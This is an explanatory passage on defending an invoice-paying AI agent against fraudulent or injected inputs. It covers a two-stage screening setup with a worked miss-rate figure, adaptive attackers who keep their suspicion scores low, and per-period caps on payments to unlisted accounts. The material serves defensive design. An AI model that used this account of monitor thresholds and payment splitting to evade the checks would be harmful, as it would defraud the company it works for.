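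When a cheaper model screens inputs first, the main model never receives the attacks that the first one misses. If the first model misses 2% of attacks and the main model misses 10% of those it receives, the total miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%. The first model's threshold should therefore be low, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check.

For the invoice, a moderately suspicious score could trigger a lookup in the supplier register, and a call to the supplier if the account isn't listed. Some actions, such as a first payment to a new account, should get the more thorough check whatever their score, because an adaptive attacker will try to keep the score low.

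Permissions limit the damage when an attack gets past the checks. Suppose attackers send 100 false invoices for 1,840 euros each and ten get through. Without a limit, the company loses 18,400 euros. If the agent can pay at most 200 euros to an unlisted account, the company loses at most 2,000 euros on those ten payments. The limit has to cover the total paid to all unlisted accounts over a period, or an attacker could split a large theft into many small payments.
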